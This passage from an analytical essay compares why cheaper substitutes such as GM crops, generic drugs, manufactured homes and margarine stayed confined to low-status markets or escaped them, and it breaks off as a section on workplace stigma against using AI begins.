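These settlements total nearly $2.4 billion. A seed company now has good reason to wait until every large importing country has approved a new variety, so the slowest approval delays the launch for farmers everywhere. But fear of lawsuits can't by itself explain why modified crops stay out of food, since two of the three cases concerned maize, and more than nine tenths of American maize is still modified. That fear matters more for wheat and rice, because the first company to sell a modified variety would put at risk an export trade that is free of modified grain.

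### Golden Rice and its opponents

Golden Rice is designed to benefit the people who eat it. Its added genes make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and the scientists who developed it meant it for poor children whose diets lack the vitamin. Small farmers would pay no royalties for the trait. The inventors announced the first version in 2000, but the Philippines did not permit commercial growing until July 2021.

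Activists were not the only cause of the long delay. Stone and Glover (2017), in *Disembedding Grain*, blame the difficulty of breeding the trait into varieties that yield as well as those farmers already grow. An early candidate did worse in the field than its unmodified parent, so the developers had to start again with another candidate.

The Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permit on April 17, 2024, and ordered a halt to commercial planting of Golden Rice and to work on a Bt eggplant. It was ruling on a petition for a writ of kalikasan, a Philippine remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. That August the court withdrew one item of its order but upheld the rest, citing the lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, the newspaper Inquirer reports. PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local variety, asked the Supreme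 Court to reverse the decision. In December 2025 the ban remained in force while the Supreme Court reviewed it, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

The petitioners included Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of Philippine farmers and scientists. GMWatch's *All commercial propagation of golden rice and Bt eggplant must be stopped* carries MASIPAG's statement, which calls the crops "unwanted, unnecessary" and defends farmers' right to health and a balanced ecology. MASIPAG instead wants farming that farmers direct and that draws on local diversity. PAN Asia Pacific's *Court Victory Vs. Golden Rice And Bt Eggplant In The Philippines ‘inspiring’* adds that such technologies serve profit and endanger biodiversity. Critics also argue that vegetables and vitamin supplements treat vitamin A deficiency without making poor farmers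 depend on a laboratory's seed, and that nobody can recall a gene once it has spread to other plants.

The health objection has the weakest support, since science academies and regulators have repeatedly found the modified crops on the market safe to eat. The charge of profiteering doesn't fit Golden Rice well, because a public institute developed the local variety. More safety tests would not settle the objections about who controls seed and whether a rice variety is the right answer to a poor diet, because those objections don't depend on the crop being dangerous. No new crop could meet the standard of "full scientific certainty", and existing crops probably couldn't either.

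The Philippines does not apply that standard to maize. Its farmers were growing modified maize on 741,000 hectares by early 2025, up from about 11,000 two decades earlier, and most of it goes to animal feed. The country has halted genetic modification in rice, which Filipinos eat every day, under the same regulators and constitution.

### Insulin and cheese

Diabetics once depended on insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. In 1978 scientists put the human insulin gene into bacteria, and American regulators approved the resulting insulin in 1982. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) cites this insulin as a well-known use of the technique that produced the first modified crops. The new insulin met little lasting opposition from patients and became the standard treatment.

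Cheesemakers curdle milk with chymosin, an enzyme that traditionally came from the stomachs of calves. American regulators approved chymosin from genetically modified microbes in 1990, and most cheese made in the United States now uses it. In Europe, cheese made this way needs no GM label, because the law covers food made from a modified organism but not food made with the help of one. Guerrero observes that modified microbes are common in Spanish food processing and that few people know this.

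These products avoided suspicion for different reasons. Patients knew, or could easily find out, that their insulin came from modified bacteria, but they needed it and a doctor recommended it. Most cheese eaters don't know about the enzyme. Both products are made in closed tanks, so neither raises the worry about genes spreading through fields, and a critic of modified crops can accept them without contradiction. The comparison shows that most people don't reject the technique itself, but not how much the visible benefit, the unnoticed ingredient and the closed tanks each contributed to acceptance.

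### Europe's new rules

On June 17, 2026, the EU adopted a separate law for plants made with new genomic techniques, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from an unrelated species. The European Commission states that the law entered into force on July 16, 2026, and will apply from July 17, 2028. Until then, the old rules on genetically modified organisms cover these plants.

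European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out the two categories the law creates. Category 1 plants have limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. They are exempt from most of the old rules, and food made from them will not need a label, though bags of seed will. Category 2 plants have more extensive changes and will still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label, and member states may ban their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use either kind.

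Plants that tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide can't enter category 1, however small the genetic change. American farmers adopted these two traits almost universally, so category 1 excludes the crops that already dominate elsewhere. Conventional modified crops with genes from other species also remain under the old rules. Opponents still consider the law far too lenient. A statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accuses lawmakers of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

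From 2028, European shops could sell gene-edited food without a label. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) gives low-gluten wheat as an example. If food companies readily buy edited crops, the label was probably a large part of what kept older genetically modified crops out of European food. But they may not, because seed bags will be labelled, so any supermarket that wants to advertise unedited bread can demand it from its suppliers.

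## How did generic drugs become the standard choice?

Generic drugs spread beyond low-status markets partly because American pharmacists and insurers choose the cheaper product on patients' behalf, even though many doctors and patients still prefer the brand. European food manufacturers also choose on their customers' behalf, but they leave out genetically modified ingredients that some shoppers would have bought.

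### From a fifth to nine tenths

Generics rose from 19 percent of American prescriptions in 1984 to 33 percent in 1990, 52 percent in 2002 and 89 percent in 2024, according to PhRMA (2026), the trade association of brand-name drugmakers. The Association for Accessible Medicines' *2026 U.S. Generic & Biosimilar Medicines Savings Report* (2026), the generic industry's annual count, reports that Americans filled 4 billion generic prescriptions for $106 billion in 2025, and 485 million brand-name prescriptions for $804 billion. Generics were therefore 89 percent of prescriptions that year but 11.6 percent of spending.

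That works out at about $26 for a generic prescription and $1,660 for a brand-name one, but the gap is a poor measure of the saving on any particular drug, because much of the brand-name money goes on new, patented medicines that have no generic version. Comparing generics with their brand-name originals gives a better measure. Cook, in *How Increased Competition from Generic Drugs Has Affected Prices and Returns*, a 1998 study for the Congressional Budget Office, found that generics cost about 60 percent as much as the brand when up to ten companies made them, and less than half as much when more did.

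Generics' share of prescriptions has slipped a little from its peak. ASPE, the research office of the US health department, put it at 91 percent in 2022. Patients haven't gone back to brands. Generic prescriptions rose slightly between 2024 and 2025, but brand-name prescriptions rose faster, from 435 million to 485 million.

### Making substitution legal

Pharmacists now routinely substitute generics for brand-name drugs, but they once risked prosecution for substitution. *The New York Anti-Substitution Law* (1907), a journal notice, describes a new state law that made it a misdemeanour to dispense anything other than the prescribed product. Pharmacists lost the right to work in the trade after a third offence. The notice praises the law for forcing druggists to be honest. Honesty was a reasonable concern when patients could not know what a substitute contained.

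The later laws had more commercial origins. *Comparing Generic Drug Markets in Europe and the United States* (Wouters, Kanavos and McKee, 2017) describes how the National Pharmaceutical Council, which represented brand-name companies, began lobbying against substitution after the first reports of it in the late 1940s. The council allied itself with the main associations of doctors and pharmacists. Apparently in return, it helped pharmacists lobby against supermarkets that had started selling medicines. Forty-four states had banned substitution by 1959. The evidence that established producers sought a rule against a cheaper rival is much stronger here than for American home builders. But the council also had a scientific argument, since nobody at the time could be sure that the copies worked as well as the originals.

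The alliance broke up when its members' interests changed. State spending on health care grew quickly in the 1960s and 1970s, and pharmacists wanted a larger part in treating patients. Kentucky repealed its ban in 1972, all but three states allowed substitution by 1980, and the last three followed by 1984. The new laws let pharmacists dispense a generic for a prescribed brand unless the doctor had specifically forbidden it. Some states made substitution compulsory.

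Generics could now spread without doctors changing their habits, and doctors mostly didn't change them. *The Case for Reforming Drug Naming* reports that in 2003 American doctors typically still wrote the brand name in 79 percent of cases where a generic existed. Pharmacists made the switch instead, and by 1989 most generic sales in pharmacies came from prescriptions that named a brand. Pharmacists had a financial reason to substitute, because they earned about $13 on a generic prescription of 100 pills and $10 on the branded equivalent.

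Generics had only 19 percent of the market in 1984, even though substitution was legal everywhere, because most drugs had no generic version.

### A cheaper way to get approval

Until 1984, a company that wanted to copy most drugs approved since 1962 had to prove their safety and effectiveness again, because the original manufacturer's unpublished test results were trade secrets. Few companies thought this was worth the expense. In 1983, only 35 percent of top-selling drugs with expired patents had a generic version, not counting antibiotics and older drugs, which already had a simpler approval process.

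The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 let generic drug makers rely on the original safety tests. They had to show only that their version was bioequivalent, meaning the body absorbs the active ingredient at the same rate and to the same extent. They could also run their tests before the patent expired. For top-selling drugs, the average wait for a generic after a patent expired fell from more than three years to less than three months, and by 1998 nearly all of these drugs had generic competitors once their patents expired.

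Brand-name companies got longer patents in return. An extension could restore half the time a drug had spent in clinical trials and all the time the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to review it, up to five years in total. Extensions averaged about three years. Cook estimated that the growth of generics still cut the expected profit from a new drug by about 12 percent, though the Act caused only part of that growth. Brand-name companies nevertheless increased their research spending from 14.7 percent of sales in 1983 to 19.4 percent in 1995.

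### What the 80 to 125 percent rule means

A typical bioequivalence study enrols 24 to 36 healthy adults, who take one dose of the generic and one of the brand at different times. Researchers take repeated blood samples to measure the drug's peak concentration and total exposure over time. For each measure, they divide the generic average by the brand average and calculate a 90 percent confidence interval, a range around the ratio that allows for chance in a small sample. The FDA requires the whole interval to lie between 80 and 125 percent on both measures.

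FDA doctors chose the limits because they judged that, for most drugs, a 20 percent difference in blood concentration has no important medical effect. The generic's concentration can't be more than 20 percent below the brand's, nor the brand's more than 20 percent below the generic's. The second condition sets the upper limit at 125 percent of the brand's concentration, because 1 ÷ 0.8 is 1.25.

Many people think the rule lets a generic pill contain anywhere from 80 to 125 percent of the stated dose. It doesn't, since the pill must contain the same amount of the active ingredient as the brand. Nor can the average concentration in the blood differ by 20 percent, because part of the interval would then fall outside the limits. On a logarithmic scale, the interval is

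ln(ratio) ± t × s × √(2 ÷ n)

where n is the number of volunteers, s measures how much one person's result varies from dose to dose, and t is about 1.7. With 24 volunteers and an s of 0.2, the interval extends about 10 percent either side of the ratio. The generic passes only if its measured ratio lies between about 88 and 113 percent. A larger study gives a narrower interval, so with 96 volunteers a ratio as low as 84 percent could pass.

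In practice, approved generics come much closer than that. *Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs* (Davit, Nwakama and colleagues, 2009) analysed 2,070 studies of generics that the FDA approved between 1996 and 2007. On average, total exposure differed from the brand's by 3.56 percent and peak concentration by 4.35 percent. In nearly 98 percent of the studies, total exposure differed by less than 10 percent. Davit and her colleagues worked for the FDA and included only studies that met its limits. Companies didn't have to submit failed studies until 2009, so some of these generics may have passed only on a second attempt.

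Doctors' objections concern particular drugs. The American Academy of Neurology opposed switching epilepsy patients to generics without their doctor's approval, after a few reports of seizures following a switch. Some Israeli patients needed higher doses after changing to a generic form of the blood thinner warfarin. The FDA has since set tighter limits, of about 90 to 111 percent, for drugs such as warfarin where a small difference can be dangerous. Each study also compares a generic with the brand, not with other generics, so a patient can move from a generic 5 percent above the brand to one 5 percent below it, a change of about 10 percent.

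### The patient's share of the bill

Insurance can weaken a cheap product's price advantage. Suppose a brand-name drug costs $40, the generic costs $20, and the patient pays 20 percent of either. The patient then pays $8 for the brand or $4 for the generic, and many people who would not pay $20 extra for a familiar name will pay $4 extra. Insurers and other third parties paid 20 percent of the country's retail drug spending in 1972 and 60 percent in 1995, so this effect might have become a serious obstacle to generics.

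Insurers encouraged patients to choose generics by charging a higher fixed fee, or copayment, for the brand. They also hired pharmacy benefit managers, companies that draw up lists of preferred drugs and negotiate prices. Health plans that charged at least $2 more for the brand had as much generic substitution as plans that made it compulsory. Among 21 drugs that first faced generics between 1991 and 1993, the brand lost an average of 44 percent of its market in the first full year.

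Brand-name companies generally kept raising their list prices faster than inflation instead of cutting them in response, which suggests that they would rather earn more from loyal buyers than compete for the rest.

By 2009 generics accounted for 74.5 percent of prescriptions, according to GaBI Online's *Brand loyalty, generic entry and price competition in the US* (2010), so most of the rise came after the states had legalised substitution and Congress had simplified approval. Pressure from insurers and the expiry of patents on many best-selling drugs are both likely reasons. Nobody has convincingly separated their effects, and neither could have mattered much while there were few generics to buy.

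### When a generic injures someone

American patients can usually sue a drug company that failed to warn them of a danger. In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), the Supreme Court allowed such a claim against a brand-name manufacturer even though the FDA had approved the label. Two years later it ruled the other way for generics, in a case about metoclopramide, a drug for digestive disorders. Public Citizen's *PLIVA v. Mensing* explains that long-term use of the drug has been linked with tardive dyskinesia, a disabling movement disorder.

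State law required a manufacturer that knew of a danger to give an adequate warning, but federal rules, as the FDA interpreted them, prevented generic companies from changing their labels on their own. In *PLIVA, Inc., et al. v. Mensing* (2011), as summarised by Justia, the Court decided that the two duties conflicted and that federal law prevailed. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), it extended generic companies' protection to claims that the drug itself was badly designed. Karen Bartlett had lost most of her skin and much of her sight after taking a generic painkiller, and a jury had awarded her $21 million. The Court threw out the award because the company could not change the drug or its label.

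Critics object that a patient's right to compensation now depends on whether the pharmacist dispensed the brand or the generic. The patients in the 2011 case had prescriptions for the brand, Reglan, but received the generic, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Strengthens Preemption Defense for Manufacturers* (2011). Had they received Reglan, they could have sued. The laws that made generics common thus took a legal remedy away from people who may not have known that a choice existed. The FDA proposed in 2013 to let generic companies update their own warnings, which would have reopened them to lawsuits, but withdrew the proposal in 2018. Courts in California and Massachusetts have allowed some patients to sue the brand-name company over a generic it didn't make, but most other courts have refused. Patients everywhere can still sue over a badly made batch.

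Legal protection from lawsuits over their labels can't explain how generics moved beyond low-status markets, because they already made up about three quarters of prescriptions when the Supreme Court granted it. There is a reasonable case for the protection, since juries would otherwise punish generic companies for labels they had no power to change, and lawsuits would raise the price of drugs that sell on thin margins.

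### Is the distrust justified?

By 2008, researchers had published 47 studies comparing generic and brand-name heart drugs, 38 of them randomised trials. The two did equally well in all seven trials of beta-blockers and ten of eleven trials of diuretics, but only five of seven trials of calcium channel blockers. Pooled results showed no sign that brands were better, although the 837 people in that analysis were too few to reveal a rare harm. Over the same period, 23 of 43 editorials on the subject were negative about substitution. In a 2016 survey that Wouters and colleagues cite, 27 percent of American doctors still believed that generics caused more side effects.

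People who know more about medicines are less willing to pay for the brand. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, matched the purchases of American households with a survey of their occupations and knowledge of medicines. A pack of 100 Bayer aspirins cost $6.29, and a pharmacy chain's own cost $1.99. The average household chose a national brand for 26 percent of its headache remedies, but pharmacists did so for only 9 percent. The difference remained after accounting for income, place and shop. Health workers who no longer had a job also favoured the cheaper product, so free samples at work don't explain the difference. Shoppers who could name the active ingredients were 19 percentage points more likely to buy the shop's brand than those who could name none.

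The stigma against generics is mostly a suspicion that they are harmful, since few people see what is in someone else's medicine cabinet. It seems weaker than the early history of generics would suggest. No one automatically swaps a shopper's branded headache pills for generics, and no insurer charges extra for the brand, yet the average household still bought the generic three times out of four. But those purchases date from 2004 to 2011, when generics were already familiar.

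Some of the suspicion of generics was deserved. In 1989 investigators revealed that FDA employees had taken bribes from generic companies to speed up their applications. One company, Vitarine, had passed its test by submitting the brand-name drug in place of its own. Congress responded in 1992 with a law that lets the FDA bar offenders from the industry. Generics' share of prescriptions kept rising through the scandal, perhaps because insurers and pharmacists still had as much reason to favour them.

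Later failures were less blatant but more instructive about the test. In 2012 the FDA concluded that a generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL did not work as well as the original. The agency had approved the 300-milligram pill based on a study of the 150-milligram one, because a high dose might have caused seizures in volunteers. The agency had followed its rule, but nobody had tested the pill that patients were taking. In 2013 the Indian manufacturer Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and lying to the FDA, and paid $500 million. In 2018 regulators found a probable carcinogen in generic versions of the blood-pressure drug valsartan.

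Brand-name companies have had factory failures too, including a large recall of children's Tylenol in 2010. Distrust of a particular manufacturer can be sensible, but a patient has little chance to act on it when the pharmacist chooses the supplier.

### Countries where generics spread slowly

In 2013 generics filled 83 percent of prescriptions in Britain, 80 percent in Germany, 19 percent in Italy and 17 percent in Switzerland. Prices explain part of the difference. Swiss manufacturers charged more than six times as much for generics as British manufacturers did, so a Swiss patient or insurer had less to gain by switching.

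A big discount helps generics replace a brand, but so do rules about who chooses the drug. Within three months of the first British generic of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, the generic price had fallen to about a fifth of the brand's, and generics had more than 90 percent of the market. In Spain, generic ramipril arrived at about 60 percent of the brand's price and had only a tenth of the market a year later. French generics also stayed expensive, at about two thirds of the brand's price, but still won a high share within a few years.

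In Japan, generics gained little ground until the government paid pharmacies and hospitals more for using them. Japanese doctors had long sold medicines themselves and earned a margin on them, which gave them little reason to prescribe cheap ones. In 2008 the government changed the prescription form so that pharmacists could substitute a generic unless the doctor signed to forbid it. Generics' share of the market open to them was about a third in 2005 and only slightly higher in 2009. It rose much faster after the government increased the payments, and reached nearly four fifths in 2020. Late that year the manufacturer Kobayashi Kako contaminated an antifungal drug with a sleeping pill, and more than 200 patients reported harm. Failures at other manufacturers and shortages followed, but generics kept most of the market.

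### Biosimilars

Biologics, such as antibodies for arthritis and cancer, are medicines made in living cells. Another manufacturer can't copy one exactly, so regulators approve a close match, known as a biosimilar. Congress created a shortened approval route in 2010, and the FDA approved the first biosimilar, Zarxio, in March 2015, as Long (2026) recounts in testimony to the Senate.

Biosimilars have caught on much more slowly than generics did. Lachman Consultants' *AAM Releases Generic and Biosimilar Savings Report for 2024* (2025) gives the industry's estimate that biosimilars saved Americans $20.2 billion in 2024, compared with $446.8 billion from generics. Regulators are now trying to remove the same barriers for biosimilars. In October 2025 the FDA proposed to stop requiring, in many cases, a clinical trial that compares the biosimilar's effectiveness with the original's. The agency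 estimates that such a trial takes one to three years and costs $24 million on average. Pharmacists may substitute a biosimilar without asking the doctor only if the FDA has designated it interchangeable. In 2024 the agency proposed to drop the extra studies it had usually expected for that designation.

Insurers are a harder problem, because they may save more by favouring the brand. Manufacturers pay benefit managers rebates to put a drug on the preferred list, and a large rebate on an expensive drug can be worth more to the managers than a low price. PhRMA, whose members pay those rebates, says that three benefit managers control 80 percent of the market. The arthritis drug Humira got its first American biosimilar competitor in January 2023, but biosimilars had only about 2 percent of the market by the end of that year. Their share rose sharply in 2024, after CVS Caremark, one of the three,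 removed Humira from its main lists and favoured a biosimilar sold with a CVS affiliate. Until then, most patients and doctors had not switched, although a cheaper version had been available for more than a year.

The Association for Accessible Medicines' *The U.S. Generic & Biosimilar Medicines Savings Report 2025* (2025) warns of a "biosimilar void", in which many biologics will lose patent protection with no cheaper version in development. Making substitution easier won't help patients who need those drugs, just as it did little for most American patients before 1984.

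## What separates the technologies that stayed confined from those that did not?

Generic drugs escaped their low-status market and manufactured homes did not, although both kept a large price advantage. The table compares them with the other two cases. Modified crops have two columns because farmers quickly adopted them for feed and fibre, while food companies mostly refused them. Every column covers the United States, and the one on modified food also covers Europe.

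| | Manufactured homes | New nuclear plants | Modified crops for feed and fibre | Modified crops for food | Generic drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the cost advantage last? | Yes | No, costs soared from the 1970s | Yes | Probably for farmers; shoppers would save a cent or two | Yes |
| Who can tell the difference? | Buyers and neighbours | Neighbours, but not electricity customers | Farmers | Shoppers, where there is a label | Patients and pharmacists |
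| Who can refuse it? | Zoning boards and lenders | Federal and state regulators | Regulators and farmers | Food companies, importers and regulators | Regulators, doctors, pharmacists and insurers |
| Who gains from it? | Buyers | Utilities and their customers | Farmers and seed companies | Mostly farmers | Insurers, pharmacists and patients |
| Who bears the liability or loss? | Owners, and lenders when borrowers default | Reactor owners, up to a cap | Seed companies | Seed companies | Often the patient, for poor warnings |
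| What eased confinement? | Little so far; Congress dropped the chassis rule | Nothing yet; regulators are rewriting the rules | Never confined | Nothing yet; EU label exemptions for some edited plants start in 2028 | Substitution laws, simpler approval and pressure from insurers |
| After how long? | 50 years, from the HUD code to the new law | Still stalled after more than 40 years | – | Still confined after 30 years | Over 40 years, from the state bans of the 1950s to a majority of prescriptions |

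### What matches the outcomes

The difference that best fits the outcomes is whether the people who can refuse the product also share in the savings. Farmers choose their own seed and keep the extra profit. Pharmacists and insurers choose generic drugs and keep part of the savings. But a zoning board gains nothing when a family buys a cheaper house, and a supermarket would gain almost nothing from genetically modified wheat. Nuclear regulators are blamed for accidents and get little credit for cheap electricity.

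With only five cases, some feature will separate them, so this match proves little by itself. Better evidence comes from the drug market, where the gatekeeper's gain changed while the medicines stayed the same. Generics spread quickly in Japan once the government paid pharmacies and hospitals enough to use them. In the United States, the cheaper copies of Humira sold poorly as long as benefit managers could earn more from the brand's rebates.

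Visibility explains the difference less well. Electricity customers can't tell when their power is nuclear, but this didn't protect nuclear power, because the objections came from neighbours and voters. Patients can tell a generic drug from a brand, but their neighbours have no say in whether they take it. Visibility seems to hurt a product mainly when the people who notice it can also block it. It also matters whether a rule makes the difference visible. The permanent chassis marked a manufactured home as a trailer, and the European label marks modified food, but no rule requires patients to show anyone their generic pills.

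An official finding that the cheap product is as good as the standard one clearly helped generic drugs, because insurers and pharmacists could rely on the bioequivalence test. Official assurance has not been enough elsewhere. Manufactured homes became much safer under the HUD code, but the industry still shrank. Regulators have repeatedly found modified crops safe to eat, but food companies still avoid them.

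Liability doesn't distinguish the technologies that stayed confined from those that did not. Reactor owners' liability has been capped since before nuclear power stalled, and the stall has continued. Two of the three big crop settlements concerned maize, which American farmers kept planting. Generic drug companies won their legal protection only after they had most of the market.

One more feature belongs to generics alone among the four. Their opponents split, when pharmacists left the alliance that had kept substitution illegal.

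### Margarine

Margarine can test these conditions because they were not drawn from its history. It reached the American market in 1873 as a cheaper substitute for butter, according to Zócalo Public Square's *When the Government Decided the Spread on Your Toast Should Be Pink*. National Geographic reports that poor people welcomed it, dairy farmers were horrified, and 37 companies were making it within a decade. The farmers lobbied Congress, which imposed a tax of two cents a pound in August 1886.

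Undyed margarine is whitish and looks like lard, so manufacturers coloured it yellow. By 1902, as The Society Pages recounts, 32 states with 80 percent of the population had banned the colouring, and that year Congress raised the federal tax fivefold. Families could still buy white margarine, but everyone at the table could see that it wasn't butter.

Margarine seems to have stayed cheaper than butter for most of its history, though taxes reduced its price advantage. Lane (2022), in *Stomping the Margarine*, describes the 1886 tax as making margarine more expensive than butter, but that can't have lasted. Minnesota added its own ten-cent tax in 1933, and The Columbian's *Why Minn. once required margarine to be pink* reports that the state and federal taxes together brought margarine closer to the price of butter, which implies it was still cheaper.

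Some sellers got round the colour laws legally by including a packet of yellow dye with the margarine. The Delrich brand built a pouch of colouring into the bag so that customers could knead it in. Other sellers smuggled yellow margarine into states that banned it and passed it off as butter. The Science History Institute names four men who went to federal prison for illegal trade in margarine.

Congress repealed the margarine tax in 1950, after 64 years. By 1955, thirteen of the fifteen states that had banned yellow margarine had lifted their restrictions, and in 1957 Americans for the first time ate more margarine than butter per head. Wisconsin was the last state to lift its ban, in 1967, amid large-scale smuggling from neighbouring states. American Heritage, which gives these dates, also reports that the Depression and wartime rationing had already led many people to try margarine, which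 made the tax look out of date. Sales were therefore partly a cause of the repeal as well as an effect.

The opponents of margarine split, much as the opponents of generics did. By 1950 manufacturers were making much of it from crops grown by American farmers, and farmers' united opposition began to weaken, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Minnesota's Margarine Battles, 1885–1975*. The state Farm Bureau, whose soybean growers supplied the oil, supported Minnesota's repeal of its margarine colour law in 1963. *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter* (Dupré, 1999) uses interest-group theory to compare the American rules with the Canadian ones, which were stricter and lasted longer. Quebec still banned yellow margarine when the article appeared.

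Margarine only partly fits the condition about savings. Shoppers chose it for themselves and kept the saving throughout, yet it trailed butter for more than eighty years. Keeping the saving isn't enough when a third party can tax the product or make it look unappetising. Margarine also escaped confinement without a pharmacist or insurer choosing for shoppers, so a change in who chooses can't be the only way out.

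Margarine overtook butter soon after most of the colour laws had gone, which is some evidence that a compulsory mark holds a product back. But the rise could also have come from the end of the federal tax in the same period, from habits that had changed under rationing, or from advertising that promoted margarine as healthier because it had less saturated fat. The states dropped their bans in different years, so comparing sales in early and late states could show how much the colour mattered.

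### Conditions that rest on one case

Several of the conditions have only a single case behind them:

- Only generics show that an official test of equivalence, or a gatekeeper who chooses for the buyer, can bring a product out of confinement.
- Only nuclear power shows rules and project management destroying a cost advantage that once existed.
- Only manufactured housing shows the effect of expensive credit over decades.
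- Only modified wheat and rice show one importing country's refusal keeping a product off farms elsewhere, and both belong to the modified-crop case.

Two cases, generics and margarine, support the condition that opponents are split. Three cases, the chassis, the label and the white margarine, support the condition about a compulsory mark, though surveys in Vermont suggest that a label can also reassure people. Every case gives some support to the condition about who gets the saving, but this condition is also the loosest, because one can nearly always find somebody who could have refused a product and would have gained nothing from it.

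### Choosing cases because they stalled

People cite these four technologies because they stalled or nearly did, so the cases can help explain how confinement works but can't be used to estimate how common it is. This selection also weakens the evidence for the conditions, because a feature that all the stalled technologies share may be just as common among those that spread. Cars, for example, are also visible to neighbours, and they spread widely.

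A forecaster needs to know how often cheaper substitutes end up confined, and how often the ones that spread faced the same obstacles. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of confined technologies and 20 percent of those that spread faced a gatekeeper who got none of the saving. If 5 percent of all cheaper substitutes end up confined, a new one that faces such a gatekeeper has a 17 percent chance of confinement. If 30 percent do, the chance is 63 percent. Neither the overall rate nor the 20 percent can be estimated from the four cases, and estimating the 20 percent would require data on technologies that spread without trouble.

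AI Impacts has run into the same problem with a larger collection of cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* examines when concern about harm to others can overcome a large incentive to pursue a technology, to help predict how attitudes to AI might affect its development. The researchers find cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, then choose a promising one and answer a standard set of questions about it.

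AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* covers three cases investigated so far: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere), and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. It also lists eleven plausible but unexamined cases, including airships, fracking and modified crops "in some countries". Manufactured homes and generics aren't on the list. Few of the entries are cheaper versions of something people already buy, so the study is more about resistance in general than about confinement.

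The project values geoengineering at one to ten trillion dollars a year by the middle of the century, while AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts its cost at one to ten billion. Besides social attitudes and regulation, that essay stresses the unusual influence that scientists have early on. Research on geoengineering was taboo among climate scientists until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers grew more than twentyfold.

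The essay finds that the ethics boards that approve medical experiments face the same lopsided incentives as nuclear regulators, which adds an example of the condition about savings from outside the four cases. It also suggests that memorable disasters shape opinion for decades, since opponents still cite Fukushima and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left men with syphilis untreated. The author isn't sure whether such events cause the opposition or just give opponents something to cite. Generics kept gaining through the 1989 bribery scandal, so a disaster isn't always enough to stop a technology.

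The essay's biggest stated reason for doubt is that nobody knows who would have made the money. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have gone to the public as cleaner air, and Pfizer may have had little to gain from selling its covid vaccine two months earlier. If nobody stood to make the trillions, there was little temptation to resist.

The objection to the four usual examples also applies to this list, since every technology on it was chosen because it was resisted. AI Impacts accepts elsewhere that most technologies face no ban and no rules strict enough to stop their progress.

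### Looking for a base rate

*The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) covers the spread of more than 100 technologies in over 150 countries since 1800. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated that countries adopted 15 of these technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. They inferred the adoption dates from the growth in use, which is steep just after a country adopts a technology and then flattens. The ten-year test for confinement will therefore classify many technologies as confined when they are only spreading at the usual speed.

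Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average of 41 years, ranging from 2 for 4G mobile networks to 117 for mechanised spindles. But they included only major technologies that rich and poor countries have widely adopted, which excludes any technology that stalled everywhere. They also measured how heavily each country uses a technology, but only relative to rich countries, so a product confined to a niche in rich countries too would show no shortfall.

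*Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest set of technologies, 130 in all. The median technology took 27.5 years to grow from 10 to 90 percent of its final level. Technologies that replaced an existing one spread more slowly than those that didn't, as one would expect if incumbents resist. A country's general acceptance of technology made no significant difference, though this is little evidence about stigma against one product. The speeds don't show how much of its market a technology won, because the statistical model estimates the final level separately for each technology in each country. A product that levels off at 6 percent of its market after 25 years counts as spreading just as fast as one that levels off at 90 percent in the same time. The study also dropped more than two thirds of its data series to ensure a good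 fit, which would probably have excluded a boom and collapse like that of mobile homes.

Comparing one technology across countries partly avoids the selection problem, because the technology stays the same while the barriers differ. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2005) does this for 20 technologies in 23 leading industrial economies. In its model, producers of an old technology pay legislators to burden a new one, but only if the new technology isn't far better and legislators are cheap to influence. Consistent with the model, technologies with a close predecessor spread more slowly, relative to other technologies, where governments were less democratic or courts less effective.

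The model's example is the railway in nineteenth-century China, where boat owners and officials who profited from canal traffic got permits refused and bridges blown up. By 1899 China had 829 kilometres of track, while Spain had about thirteen times as much on a nineteenth of the land. Margarine fits the model only partly. Butter was a close predecessor with a strong lobby, but the United States was a democracy with working courts, and its margarine tax still lasted 64 years. The model also assumes that political barriers delay a technology without stopping it for good, so it can't be used to estimate how often confinement becomes permanent.

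The closest thing to a base rate comes from *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010), the working paper behind the study that Christensen and colleagues list. It follows all 36 platform technologies that firms ever commercialised in seven markets, among them lighting, computer memory and painkillers, for an average of 50 years, including those that stayed in a niche. In 45 percent of cases, the new technology neither outperformed the best existing one nor let any firm overtake the market leader. In 22 percent, it did both. These figures probably understate how often new technologies won, because a leading firm that switched to the new technology itself doesn't count as having been overtaken.

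So new technologies often don't take over, but few of the new ones were cheap. Of the roughly 17 that performed worse than the standard technology when they arrived, only 12 percent, or about two, also cost less. That is far too few to estimate how often cheaper, worse technologies take over. Most of the seven markets are also for electronics or office equipment, where a sale doesn't depend on a zoning board or prescriber.

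## Does a stigma on using AI keep it out of high-status work?

In experiments, people think less of colleagues who use AI, and some will even pay to punish a stranger for using it. But readers usually can't tell that a text was written with AI's help, whereas passersby can see that a house was factory-built. Professionals can therefore use AI and avoid the stigma by not disclosing it, and many seem to do so.

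### How much standing people lose

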